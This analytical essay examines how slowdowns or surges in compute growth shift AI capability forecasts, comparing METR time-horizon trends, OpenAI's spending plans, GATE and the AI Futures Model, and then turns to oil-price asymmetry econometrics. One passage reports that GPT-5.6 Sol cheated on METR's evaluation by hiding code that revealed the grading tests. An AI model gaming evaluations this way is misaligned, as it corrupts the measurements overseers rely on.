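Halving the growth rate delays the target by 38 months, while doubling it brings the target forward by only 19. This is because the time needed is the distance to the target divided by the growth rate, so halving the rate doubles the time and doubling the rate halves it. Faster growth could not bring the target forward by more than 38 months, but a severe enough slowdown could delay it indefinitely.

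This result depends on measuring the effect in dates. After 38 months, cutting growth by half leaves the time horizon 141 hours below trend, while raising it by half leaves it more than 900 hours above, so the gain in hours is much larger than the loss. In doublings, the two are equal, at 2.7 each way. Someone who wants to know how long governments have to prepare will care about dates, and by that measure slower growth has the larger effect.

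The difference shrinks for small changes. Compute growth that is 10 per cent slower adds about four months, while growth that is 10 per cent faster saves a little over three. The difference disappears for a one-off loss or gain, because a laboratory that loses half its compute eventually falls one doubling time behind, and a laboratory whose compute suddenly doubles moves ahead by the same amount.

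Uncertainty about future growth makes the expected date later. If growth is equally likely to halve or double, the average wait is 47 months, nine months longer than if it stays on trend.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The model starts from a constant rate of progress, an assumption that already looked doubtful when the model appeared. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported a seven-month doubling time but noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks instead of 170.

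| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR had not retested the oldest models on the new tasks, so the newer figure for the whole period combines old and new estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results up to April, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so these two estimates barely changed.

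If the model is right, compute growth must have sped up as much as the time horizon's growth did. The two had grown at about the same rate at OpenAI, so the last column of the table also roughly shows how fast its R&D compute would have had to grow. The actual growth was much slower. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025 that its compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI's R&D spending did not quite double in dollars between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's later count of the chips available to OpenAI rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later, which implies only about fourfold growth a year, far short of 17-fold. Even the slowest rate in METR's 95 per cent interval for the period since 2023, a doubling every 161 days, would have required nearly fivefold growth a year.

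Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. But the old tasks also showed much faster progress after 2024, so the change of tasks can't explain all of the acceleration.

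Whitfill and colleagues could reply that the fast pace is only the temporary boost from reasoning training that Popst suggested, since their equations describe long-run growth and allow such jumps. But that reply becomes less convincing the longer the pace lasts, and by late 2026 the pace had lasted at least two years.

Anthropic's internal records, which METR examined for 11 weeks, provide more direct evidence. METR reported in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic did use more compute than before, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster progress.

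METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, a factor Whitfill and colleagues had excluded. METR's statement about the cause covers only training compute, so faster growth in experiment compute may have contributed.

The acceleration is uncertain. METR's wider estimate, which allows for more than statistical error, runs from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. This helps explain why Epoch AI's index of public models kept rising in a straight line.

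The evidence therefore counts against the claim that compute growth alone sets the pace of progress. A compute slowdown could still slow progress, because researchers need chips to test ideas, whether people or AI systems come up with them. But if part of the growth in capability has another source, halving compute growth would probably reduce progress by less than half, at least while that source keeps growing.

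### OpenAI's larger spending plans

The forecast's compute path also went out of date quickly. The headline of *The Information*'s 2025 article put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. In February 2026 the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the figure was $856 billion by July. These totals may not cover the same costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also spoken in 2025 of a $1.4 trillion spending commitment, so whether the later plans count as an increase depends on which earlier figure people believed.

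If OpenAI reached a larger total by raising each year's planned spending by the same percentage, its spending would grow no faster, and in the model it would gain only a few months. It would gain more if most of the extra money came in later years, because spending would then grow faster. If both 2026 plans cover the five years to 2030 and OpenAI spends $45 billion in the first year, spending has to grow about 50 per cent a year to total $600 billion and about 70 per cent a year to total $856 billion.

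If hardware costs also fall by 30 per cent a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, OpenAI's compute grows about 2.1-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.4-fold under the larger one, well below the past rate of 3.6-fold. In the model, the time horizon would grow at 60 per cent of its long-run pace under the smaller plan and 70 per cent under the larger. The extra $256 billion would reduce the slowdown but not prevent it. The conclusion is the same for any starting value between $30 billion and $60 billion.

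The plans also include compute for serving customers, but the model's input is R&D compute alone. OpenAI's costs for running its AI models rose fourfold in 2025, according to The Business Times. If serving customers keeps taking a larger share of compute, R&D compute will grow more slowly than the total.

Whether OpenAI will be able to pay is also uncertain. Under the July plan, revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and the company would still spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those years, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The revenue shortfall in November makes the plan look less secure.

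### Tasks too short to check the forecast

METR's 2026 task set cannot be used to test the forecast, because it cannot identify a model with a one-month time horizon. METR estimates a time horizon by plotting a model's success rate against the time people need for each task, and finding the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50 per cent. This requires enough tasks that the model fails, but only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and a work-month is ten times as long.

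The estimates had become very imprecise even before they reached that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than two years.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the higher one would mean that AI could do month-long tasks in June 2026, seven years before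 the date Whitfill and colleagues forecast.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks include some far longer than any in the earlier set and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

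The human completion times have weaknesses too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed too few people, chose them from too narrow a group, and used tasks so artificial that the results are almost no guide to real work. If every human time were 50 per cent too long, this forecast would not change much, because the growth rate would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the percentage error increased with task length, which is a real possibility because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

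The length of task that AI can complete may also be growing more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The data cover only five months at one company, but if the difference persists, the trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from was too fast for real research, and even their later dates would be too early for it.

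## How two larger forecasting models treat a shock: GATE and the AI Futures Model

Whitfill and colleagues take the growth of compute as given and assume that only compute improves algorithms. Two larger models each drop one of these assumptions. In *GATE*, spending on chips depends on how much AI adds to the economy. In the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, AI systems gradually take over the work of AI researchers, so better AI speeds up AI research.

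To compare them, suppose that compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year and that a shock changes this for two years. Halving the logarithmic growth rate gives 1.6-fold growth a year, and doubling it gives 6.8-fold growth. After two years, a laboratory would have 38 per cent of its planned chips if the rate were halved and almost seven times as many as planned if it were doubled.

The doubling is the larger shock because it adds a year's worth of growth each year, while the halving removes half a year's worth. A test for asymmetry should therefore compare the halving with an increase of one half, to 4.2-fold growth a year.

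### GATE: compute as an investment decision

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner runs the economy to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. At every moment, the planner divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides compute between training models and running them.

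More compute makes it possible to train models that can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Automation raises output, some of which the planner invests in more compute. Losing chips lowers output, which leaves the economy with slightly less to spend on replacing them.

Buying chips quickly costs extra. If $Q$ is the existing stock of compute, $N$ the new compute added per year and $H$ the compute that a dollar buys without any delay or shortage, annual spending is

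$$I = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1 + \frac{aN}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

Here $a$ sets how soon the extra cost begins to matter and $\chi$ how steeply it rises. Epoch AI considers values of $\chi$ above 2. The stock then changes by

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = N - \delta Q$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, about 30 per cent a year.

With $a = 1$ and $\chi = 3$ in the cost equation, values chosen only for illustration, halving the growth of compute from its normal rate initially reduces spending by 56 per cent. Doubling the growth rate takes just over three times the normal spending. It would take less than twice the normal spending if the price of chips did not depend on how fast buyers wanted them.

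The same equation also gives the purchases that a given budget allows. Halving the budget cuts purchases by a third, while raising it by half adds only a quarter. A planner with a large enough budget can always buy more, though, because the equation sets no absolute limit on supply.

### Better software and better chips

Effective compute, $E$, is the stock of compute multiplied by software efficiency, $S$. Ignoring a limit on the heat that computers can give off, which matters only for enormous stocks, it changes by

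$$\frac{dE}{dt} = E\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - \delta E + N S$$

The first term is the gain from software, which applies to every chip in use. Better hardware affects only the last term, by making new compute cheaper.

Suppose a company owns 100 chips and buys 50 more. Software that is 20 per cent more efficient improves all 150 chips, adding the equivalent of 30, while a chip design that is 20 per cent better improves only the 50 new ones, adding the equivalent of 10. If the company halves its purchases to 25 chips, the software gain falls to 25 and the hardware gain to 5. The spending cut therefore removes half the benefit of better hardware but only a sixth of the benefit of better software.

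Software progress can even outpace the loss of hardware. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, and with 30 per cent depreciation, effective compute would grow by 25 to 87 per cent a year even if nobody bought another chip. The planner would have to keep paying for software research, which in *GATE* depends on money and not on the number of chips available for experiments. That assumption is generous when applied to a chip shortage, because in the model a laboratory that lost its chips but kept its research budget would go on improving its software as before.

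### The two shocks in GATE

What follows is the direction that *GATE*'s equations imply for the two shocks, and not the output of a run.

If compute growth halves, the planner in *GATE* has fewer chips than it otherwise would, but it keeps every model already trained. New training adds to the size of the largest training run and nothing reduces it, so capability rises more slowly than planned but does not fall. The planner can also reduce the loss by moving compute between training and running models. If compute growth doubles, the planner has more compute to divide, and being able to change the split makes the gain larger than it would be with fixed shares.

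The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute, between a level where automation starts to matter and a level where AI can do everything. If these levels are five orders of magnitude apart and AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the lower one, each tenfold increase in compute adds 18 percentage points. In the middle of the range, a training run 2.6 times smaller would then lower the share by 7.5 points, and one 2.6 times larger would raise it by the same amount. Near the top, the gain is smaller than the loss because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Below the lower level, neither shock changes the share.

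The economy's output responds less evenly, and losing chips should reduce it more than gaining the same number raises it. Tasks in *GATE* are complements, so a shortage of one kind of work limits the value of all the others. When AI already does half the tasks, extra chips for those tasks add little because the tasks that still need people limit output. Taking chips away can make the automated tasks a bottleneck too.

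Both effects fade once the shock ends. After a loss, the planner has reason to buy more chips than usual, but because $\chi$ is above 2, the cost of each additional chip rises at an increasing rate. Catching up should therefore take longer than working off a surplus, which only requires the planner to buy less while old chips wear out.

A real shock would be more disruptive than this, because the planner in the basic version of *GATE* has perfect foresight. It would anticipate a two-year shortage, so the shortage would not be a shock in the sense used here. To model an unexpected shortage, a user would have to stop the simulation when the shortage began and solve it again from the new stock of chips. Epoch AI also offers a version in which investors don't know how much compute full automation requires and revise their beliefs as results come in. That is closer to January 2025, when investors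 changed their minds about DeepSeek overnight, but this version still has a single planner, so it leaves out panic, bankruptcy and the loss of lenders.

Users of GATE who want slower compute growth can make rapid expansion more expensive or chip research less productive. A second optional version of the model has the planner undervalue research, which lowers investment in it. All of these change the planner's incentives, because the planner chooses the path of compute and the user cannot set it directly.

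### The AI Futures Model: compute as a given

The AI Futures Model takes the path of compute as an input. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the model uses that path to forecast when AI will reach three main milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The second is an AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best people at almost every mental task.

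The model estimates the effective compute an automated coder would need by extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length of task that the user considers sufficient. It then works out when that much effective compute will be available. Training compute contributes directly, and software efficiency improves through research:

$$\dot S = S^{1-\beta}\,T X, \qquad X = \left[\,wK^{\rho} + (1-w)L^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}$$

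$T$ is research taste, and $X$ is the rate at which the project completes experiments. $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and $w$ is the weight on compute. As in the model from Whitfill and colleagues, $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. $\rho$ measures how easily coders and chips can replace each other.

In the AI Futures Model, AI does a larger share of the coding as effective compute rises, and its research taste improves. Both speed up software research, which raises effective compute further. If compute growth halves, the project therefore has less compute for training, experiments and running its automated coders, and the resulting weaker AI helps less with research. Doubling compute growth has the opposite effects. The model gives each use a fixed percentage of compute, so the project can't protect one by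 cutting another.

To run the shock, a user would have to change the projected compute of the leading AI project. A separate input, how much research slows when experiment compute falls tenfold, determines how much this change matters. When the shock ends, growth returns to normal, but the missing chips are not replaced because no investor in the model responds to the shortage.

The closest thing to a published shock in the AI Futures Model is its developers' comparison with their earlier model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*. The earlier model forecast a superhuman coder for January 2027, and the new one forecast it for December 2031. Of the five-year difference, the developers attribute about one year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, another to including experiment compute as an input, two to smaller speed-ups from early research automation, and the last to other changed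 inputs.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. The newer model uses slower growth. Because the developers changed compute and staff together, the comparison doesn't show how much of that one-year difference is due to compute. They also lowered the inputs without publishing the effect of raising them by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't show whether increases and decreases have effects of different sizes.

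One year is also small compared with the model's other uncertainties. Changing a single input, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Comparing two runs that differ only in compute can still show the effect of a shock, provided the user repeats the comparison across the plausible values of the other inputs.

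### A smaller model that allows a calculation

METR's alternative has eight inputs instead of 33 and leaves out both time horizons and research taste. Its central equation is

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is now the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90 per cent of them, ten times as many people are available for each one left. The share $f$ follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and never quite reaches 100 per cent.

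In the median case of METR's simulations, AI can do 99 per cent of AI research in 2032. The forecast already includes a slowdown in compute growth, from 2.6-fold a year until 2029 to a lower rate afterwards.

The published equations are simple enough to calculate the effects of the two-year shocks. The results in the table, which are not METR's own figures, assume that every input is at the middle of METR's range, the shocks start in January 2026, and compute growth drops to twofold in 2029.

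| Compute growth in 2026 and 2027 | AI can do 99% of research | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year (normal) | early 2033 | – |
| 1.6-fold (growth halved) | mid-2034 | 17 months later |
| 4.2-fold (growth up by half) | autumn 2031 | 16 months earlier |
| 6.8-fold (growth doubled) | mid-2030 | 31 months earlier |

A loss and a gain of equal size shift the date by almost the same amount. The doubling has nearly twice the effect of the halving because it is twice as large a shock. In the proportional-growth model, the shifts were unequal because the change in growth was permanent. Here, growth returns to normal after two years, leaving a one-off gap.

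Most of the delay comes after the shock. At the end of 2027, the laboratory with slower growth has 2.6 times less compute than planned, and its software is about 1.8 times less efficient. Two years later, the compute gap is the same, but the software is almost three times less efficient than it would have been. Measuring the damage when chip deliveries recover would therefore miss a large part of it.

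METR chose the inputs quickly, from other models and colleagues' guesses, and warns against putting much weight on exact dates. The model is also hard to test on old data, because it mainly describes what happens as AI does more AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. The near-symmetry is more dependable than the dates because it comes from the form of the equations.

### The same loss at a later stage

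Research automation makes the response to a shock state-dependent. In METR's model, a permanent change in compute eventually changes effective compute by a larger percentage. The ratio of the two, for small changes, is

$$1 + \frac{\zeta + \alpha v f}{\beta - \alpha v f}$$

where $v$ measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute. At the middle of METR's ranges the ratio is 2.06 when AI does no research and 2.32 when it does nearly all of it. Losing half the compute would eventually leave effective compute 4.2 times lower in the first case and five times lower in the second.

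The difference is modest because a shortage of chips never limits automated work in METR's model. Once AI can do a task, the model has it working so much faster than people that the task stops being a bottleneck, however little compute the laboratory has left. This assumption is reasonable while people still do the hardest tasks, but much less so when all of a laboratory's researchers are AI systems running on the same chips as its experiments.

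A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of compute times the square root of labour, with labour measured by how fast the researchers work. If the researchers are people and compute falls to a fifth, their number and speed stay the same, and progress becomes

$$5^{0.5} \approx 2.2$$

times slower. An exponent of 0.43 on compute instead of 0.5 would give 2.0.

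If the researchers are AI systems, a fifth of the compute also means a fifth as many of them. Five times as many researchers working side by side are worth less than researchers who work five times as fast, because they duplicate work and wait for each other. If their contribution grows only with the square root of their number, labour adds another exponent of 0.25, and progress slows by a factor of

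$$5^{0.5 + 0.25} \approx 3.3$$

The true figure could be higher, perhaps 3.5, if a shortage of chips also forced the laboratory to run each AI researcher more slowly. The exponents are rough guesses, but with any positive exponent on AI labour, the loss slows progress more after automation than before. Five times as much compute would speed up progress by the same factors, so in this formula the size of the effect depends on whether research is automated, but not on whether compute is lost or gained.

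Runs of the AI Futures Model suggest another kind of state dependence, in which superintelligence takes longer to follow the automated coder if the coder arrives later. A user noticed that a small change to one time-horizon input stretched the gap between the two from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers then delayed the automated coder to around the beginning of 2040 in two different ways, and in both runs superintelligence followed four years and two months later. The developer attributed the longer gap to slower compute growth by 2040, although the changed inputs also made automation rise more gradually.

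On this account, an early shock delays the automated coder and may also push the later stages into a period when compute is growing more slowly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, is not convinced that a later start means slower progress. He has suggested that on long timelines the final stages could be extremely fast, because so many chips will have piled up by then. The model's result depends heavily on how fast compute is growing when the automated coder arrives, whereas his argument is based on the amount already built. There is a similar disagreement about overhang after a training pause.

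### Can researchers replace chips?

All of this depends on how far additional AI researchers can make up for scarce chips. The models give very different answers because they use different values of $\rho$, which measures how easily coders and chips can replace each other. When $\rho$ is zero, as in METR's model, enough of one can always overcome a shortage of the other. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas relationship. When $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of either input increasingly limits what more of the other can do. The median estimate in the AI Futures Model is about −0.15, which makes chips and coders slight complements.

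The table shows how this affects the rate of experiments when compute falls or rises fivefold and coding labour stays the same. The calculation gives both inputs equal starting weights for illustration, and applies the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 to compute.

| $\rho$ | Five times less compute | Five times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (METR) | 1.69 times slower | 1.69 times faster |
| −0.155 (AI Futures Model) | 1.72 times slower | 1.65 times faster |
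| −2 (strong complements) | 2.1 times slower | 1.3 times faster |

The first two rows are nearly the same. When chips and coders are strong complements, a lab loses far more from a shortage than it gains from a glut, because its coders can't make full use of the extra chips. The AI Futures Model uses −2 only between different coding tasks.

Even a slight complementarity between inputs matters when one of them becomes almost unlimited. In the AI Futures Model, an infinite supply of coders would speed up research by only a finite amount. The developers' 90 per cent interval for that speed-up is twofold to about 200-fold. At the low end, the supply of chips would limit the pace of research soon after AI took over the coding. At the high end, a laboratory could make up for a severe chip shortage with more coding labour, as long as it still had enough chips to run the AI coders.

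METR defends Cobb-Douglas partly by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute doesn't change enough in its forecasts for the choice to matter. The ratio changes by a factor of 10 to 100 between now and almost full automation, and hardly changes in the slower scenarios. The choice matters most in the fastest scenarios, where the number of AI workers grows so quickly that each has much less compute than a researcher has today.

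Better research taste could make compute matter less, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. In 38 per cent of the AI Futures Model's simulations, better taste makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, even without more compute or better coding. In the median simulation, each doubling from better taste alone takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, adds that a laboratory with vast numbers of AI researchers could turn to questions that need few experiments, a possibility the model leaves out.

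The best reply, made in a comment on the model, is that researchers develop taste by running experiments, and that what they learn becomes less useful as models grow and methods change. A laboratory short of chips would then run fewer experiments and also get worse at choosing them. If this is right, treating taste as rising automatically with effective compute understates the harm from a shortage.

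There is little direct evidence on how far labour can already substitute for compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed productivity improvements of more than 100 per cent, and a METR study which found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them. Even an accurate estimate of the productivity gain would not show what AI researchers could achieve with fewer chips. A laboratory that lost experiment compute but kept its AI tools would be a much better test.

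Another objection is that both models give too much weight to compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that extending a straight line through past results would forecast better than the model until shortly before the automated coder, unless investment collapsed. Semiconductor progress was steady over time, and the commenter found that the date predicted it slightly better than past investment did. Forces that speed up a technology often roughly cancel those that slow it down.

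But if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should bend it. Another commenter cited a comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues (2013), in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Production had grown exponentially for most of the technologies, so the effects of production and time were almost impossible to separate. Past AI data have the same problem, and only a long, unexpected change in compute would resolve it.

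### Which asymmetries come from where

*GATE* assumes two of its asymmetries, and others follow from the rest of its equations. The AI Futures Model has fewer asymmetries because it takes the amount of compute as an input instead of calculating it.

| Source of asymmetry or state dependence | *GATE* | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid expansion costs more per chip | assumed | absent |
| Software improves old chips, hardware does not | assumed | absent |
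| Trained models outlast the chips | follows from the training equation | absent |
| Human tasks limit gains more than losses | follows from complementary tasks | follows, within research |
| Scarce compute slows research more than extra compute speeds it | absent | follows, but is small |
| Response changes as AI does more research | only through spending | follows from the feedback |
| Chips arrive years after the money | absent | absent unless the user builds it into the compute path |

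The missing lead times are probably the most serious gap for the shocks of 2022 to 2026. In *GATE*, a planner who pays enough gets more chips immediately. With realistic delays, a gain would arrive later than a loss of the same size, even if a model's other equations treated the two alike.

The AI Futures Model also has no link from AI's commercial success back to investment, and neither does METR's version. If a disappointing AI model led lenders to withdraw, as some feared after OpenAI's revenue shortfall, the forecasting model's user would have to guess how much compute would be lost and enter it by hand. *GATE* includes this link, but it assumes that a planner who values the whole world's consumption and never needs a loan chooses how much to invest.

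Neither model sets aside compute for safety research. A user can estimate how much a shortage delays a dangerous capability, but not whether the laboratory spends the extra time preparing for it.

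## Testing for asymmetry: what economists learned from oil prices

*GATE* and the AI Futures Model contain asymmetries because their developers wrote equations that produce them. To find out whether real losses and gains have different effects, researchers need data on both. Since the 1980s, economists have looked for this kind of asymmetry in how oil prices affect the American economy. They have far better data than exist for AI, but for much of that time they relied on a standard method that gave misleading results.

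### The boom that did not follow cheap oil

Oil prices rose before the American recessions of 1973–75, 1980–82 and 1990–91, and many economists concluded from this that expensive oil damages the economy. If the effect were symmetric, cheap oil should help it. Prices fell sharply in 1985 and 1986, but no boom followed in oil-importing countries.

In 1989 the economist Knut Mork separated oil price rises from price falls and found that rises predicted growth in US output far better than falls did. He could not rule out that falls had no effect, but he did not show that they had none, and he wrote only that the effect was "perhaps zero". Many readers nonetheless concluded that only rises matter.

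James Hamilton, another economist, later excluded rises that merely reverse a recent fall. His measure, the net oil price increase, compares the current price $p_t$ with the highest price of the past year:

$$x_t^{\text{net}} = \max\left(0,\ \log p_t - \max(\log p_{t-1}, \dots, \log p_{t-12})\right)$$

If oil falls from $40 a barrel to $20 and recovers to $30 within the year, the measure stays at zero. A further rise to $44 counts as an increase of about 10 per cent. Hamilton also used a version with a three-year window.

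Researchers put series like these, with every fall replaced by zero, into models of how an oil shock affects the economy over time. They did this partly because ordinary symmetric models gave smaller effects than they expected.

### How leaving out the falls exaggerates the rises

Kilian and Vigfusson (2011) showed in *Are the responses of the U.S. economy asymmetric in energy price increases and decreases?* that models that replace oil price falls with zeros can produce a false asymmetry. Suppose a rise in the oil price lowers output and an equal fall raises it by the same amount. Replacing the falls with zeros makes the good quarters that came with falling prices look like quarters in which the price did not change. Output in a quarter with no price change then seems higher than it was, so quarters with a price rise look worse by comparison.

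If the true effect per unit is $\beta$ in both directions, the estimate approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{1 - \mu^2/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average size of a rise, in standard deviations. For normally distributed price changes $\mu$ is about 0.8, which makes the estimate almost 50 per cent too large however much data the researcher has. The table shows what happens when a rise truly has an effect of 1 and a fall has an equal effect, a smaller one or none.

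| True effect of a fall | Effect of a rise, falls set to zero | Effect of a rise, symmetric model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Setting falls in the oil price to zero gives the right answer only if falls have no effect, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Even if they have no effect, a model that follows the economy over time gives wrong results, because it also has to predict the oil price and cannot do so properly from a series without falls.

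When researchers traced the effects over time, they also wrongly assumed that no other shocks would follow the first. In a model where only price rises affect output, this exaggerates the effect. Later shocks will sometimes push the price down anyway, and in those months the first shock only makes the fall slightly smaller, which doesn't change output. Kilian and Vigfusson instead simulated the economy many times with and without the initial shock, letting other shocks occur at random, and averaged the difference.

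With both corrections, most of the asymmetry disappeared. These are the estimated changes in US output within two years of an unexpected 15 per cent change in the oil price:

| Method | Price rise | Price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Falls set to zero | −1.1% | 0 |
| Symmetric model | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Rises and falls both included | −0.47% | +0.39% |

The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates may also explain why nobody noticed a boom in 1986. The price fell by more than 15 per cent that year, but an output gain of even a few times 0.39 per cent, spread over two years, is easy to miss among everything else that affects output.

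Kilian and Vigfusson also found that testing a model's coefficients for asymmetry can give a different answer from testing the response to a shock. With Hamilton's three-year measure, the coefficients for output were significantly asymmetric, yet output responded almost identically to typical rises and falls in oil prices. For unemployment, the test did not reject symmetry in the coefficients, but the estimated responses to large shocks looked asymmetric. A test of whether losses hurt more than gains help should therefore examine the response.

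Kilian and Vigfusson do not claim that every response to energy prices is symmetric. Their test could in principle miss a weak asymmetry, though they cite other work in which the same test detected asymmetries in more detailed data from a similar period.

### Reading the two coefficients

The basic test keeps the gains and the losses in the same regression. With $x_t$ for the shock and $y_{t+h}$ for the outcome $h$ months later,

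$$y_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \beta_h^{+}x_t^{+} + \beta_h^{-}x_t^{-} + e_{t+h}$$

As in the tests on petrol prices, $x_t^{+}$ contains only the gains and $x_t^{-}$ only the losses, as negative numbers. Each is zero in all other periods. Researchers usually add recent values of the outcome and other variables.

Each coefficient is the change in the outcome per unit of shock, so equal coefficients mean a symmetric response. If $\beta^{+}$ is 2 and $\beta^{-}$ is 3, a gain of one unit raises the outcome by 2 and a loss of one unit lowers it by 3. To show asymmetry, the researcher has to test whether the two coefficients differ from each other. It isn't enough to find that one differs significantly from zero and the other does not. The belief that only oil price rises matter took hold because people read Mork's result that way.

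An equivalent regression uses the shock and its absolute value. *Sign-Dependent Spillovers of Global Monetary Policy* does this for central banks' decisions:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \beta_h^{\text{sign}}x_t + \beta_h^{\text{abs}}|x_t| + e_{t+h}$$

*Sign-Dependent Spillovers of Global Monetary Policy* (2026) writes the response to a positive one-unit shock as $\beta^{\text{abs}} + \beta^{\text{sign}}$ and the response to a negative one as $\beta^{\text{abs}} - \beta^{\text{sign}}$. The responses of +2 and −3 in the example above correspond to a $\beta^{\text{sign}}$ of 2.5 and a $\beta^{\text{abs}}$ of −0.5. Testing for a sign effect means testing whether $\beta^{\text{abs}}$ is zero.

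### Separating sign from size

A large shock, whether positive or negative, may also have a more or less than proportional effect. In *Disentangling sign and size non-linearities*, Caravello and Martínez Bruera (2024) show how to distinguish these size effects from sign effects. Adding a term that is the same for a gain and an equal loss, such as $|x|$, detects sign effects. Adding one that changes sign with the shock, such as $x^3$, detects size effects. They recommend piecewise linear terms over powers like $x^3$, which can produce false positives. One such term counts only the part of a shock beyond some threshold in either direction.

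Some earlier studies added $x^2$ to look for size effects, but $x^2$ can pick up only sign effects because it is the same for a gain and an equal loss.

Separating the effect of a shock's sign from the effect of its size requires gains and losses to have similar size distributions. Suppose a shock's effect equals the square of its size in either direction, so a shock of 1 has an effect of 1 and a shock of 3 has an effect of 9. If every gain in the data is 3 and every loss is 1, gains seem to have three times the effect of losses per unit. The regression would show a sign effect even though a gain and a loss of the same size have the same effect.

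Caravello and Martínez Bruera applied their method to movements in oil prices around the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They found a size effect but little evidence of a sign effect. Large shocks changed industrial production more than proportionally and drew a stronger reaction from central banks. Economists who suspected that oil's effects are not proportional may therefore have been right about the size of shocks, but not about their direction.

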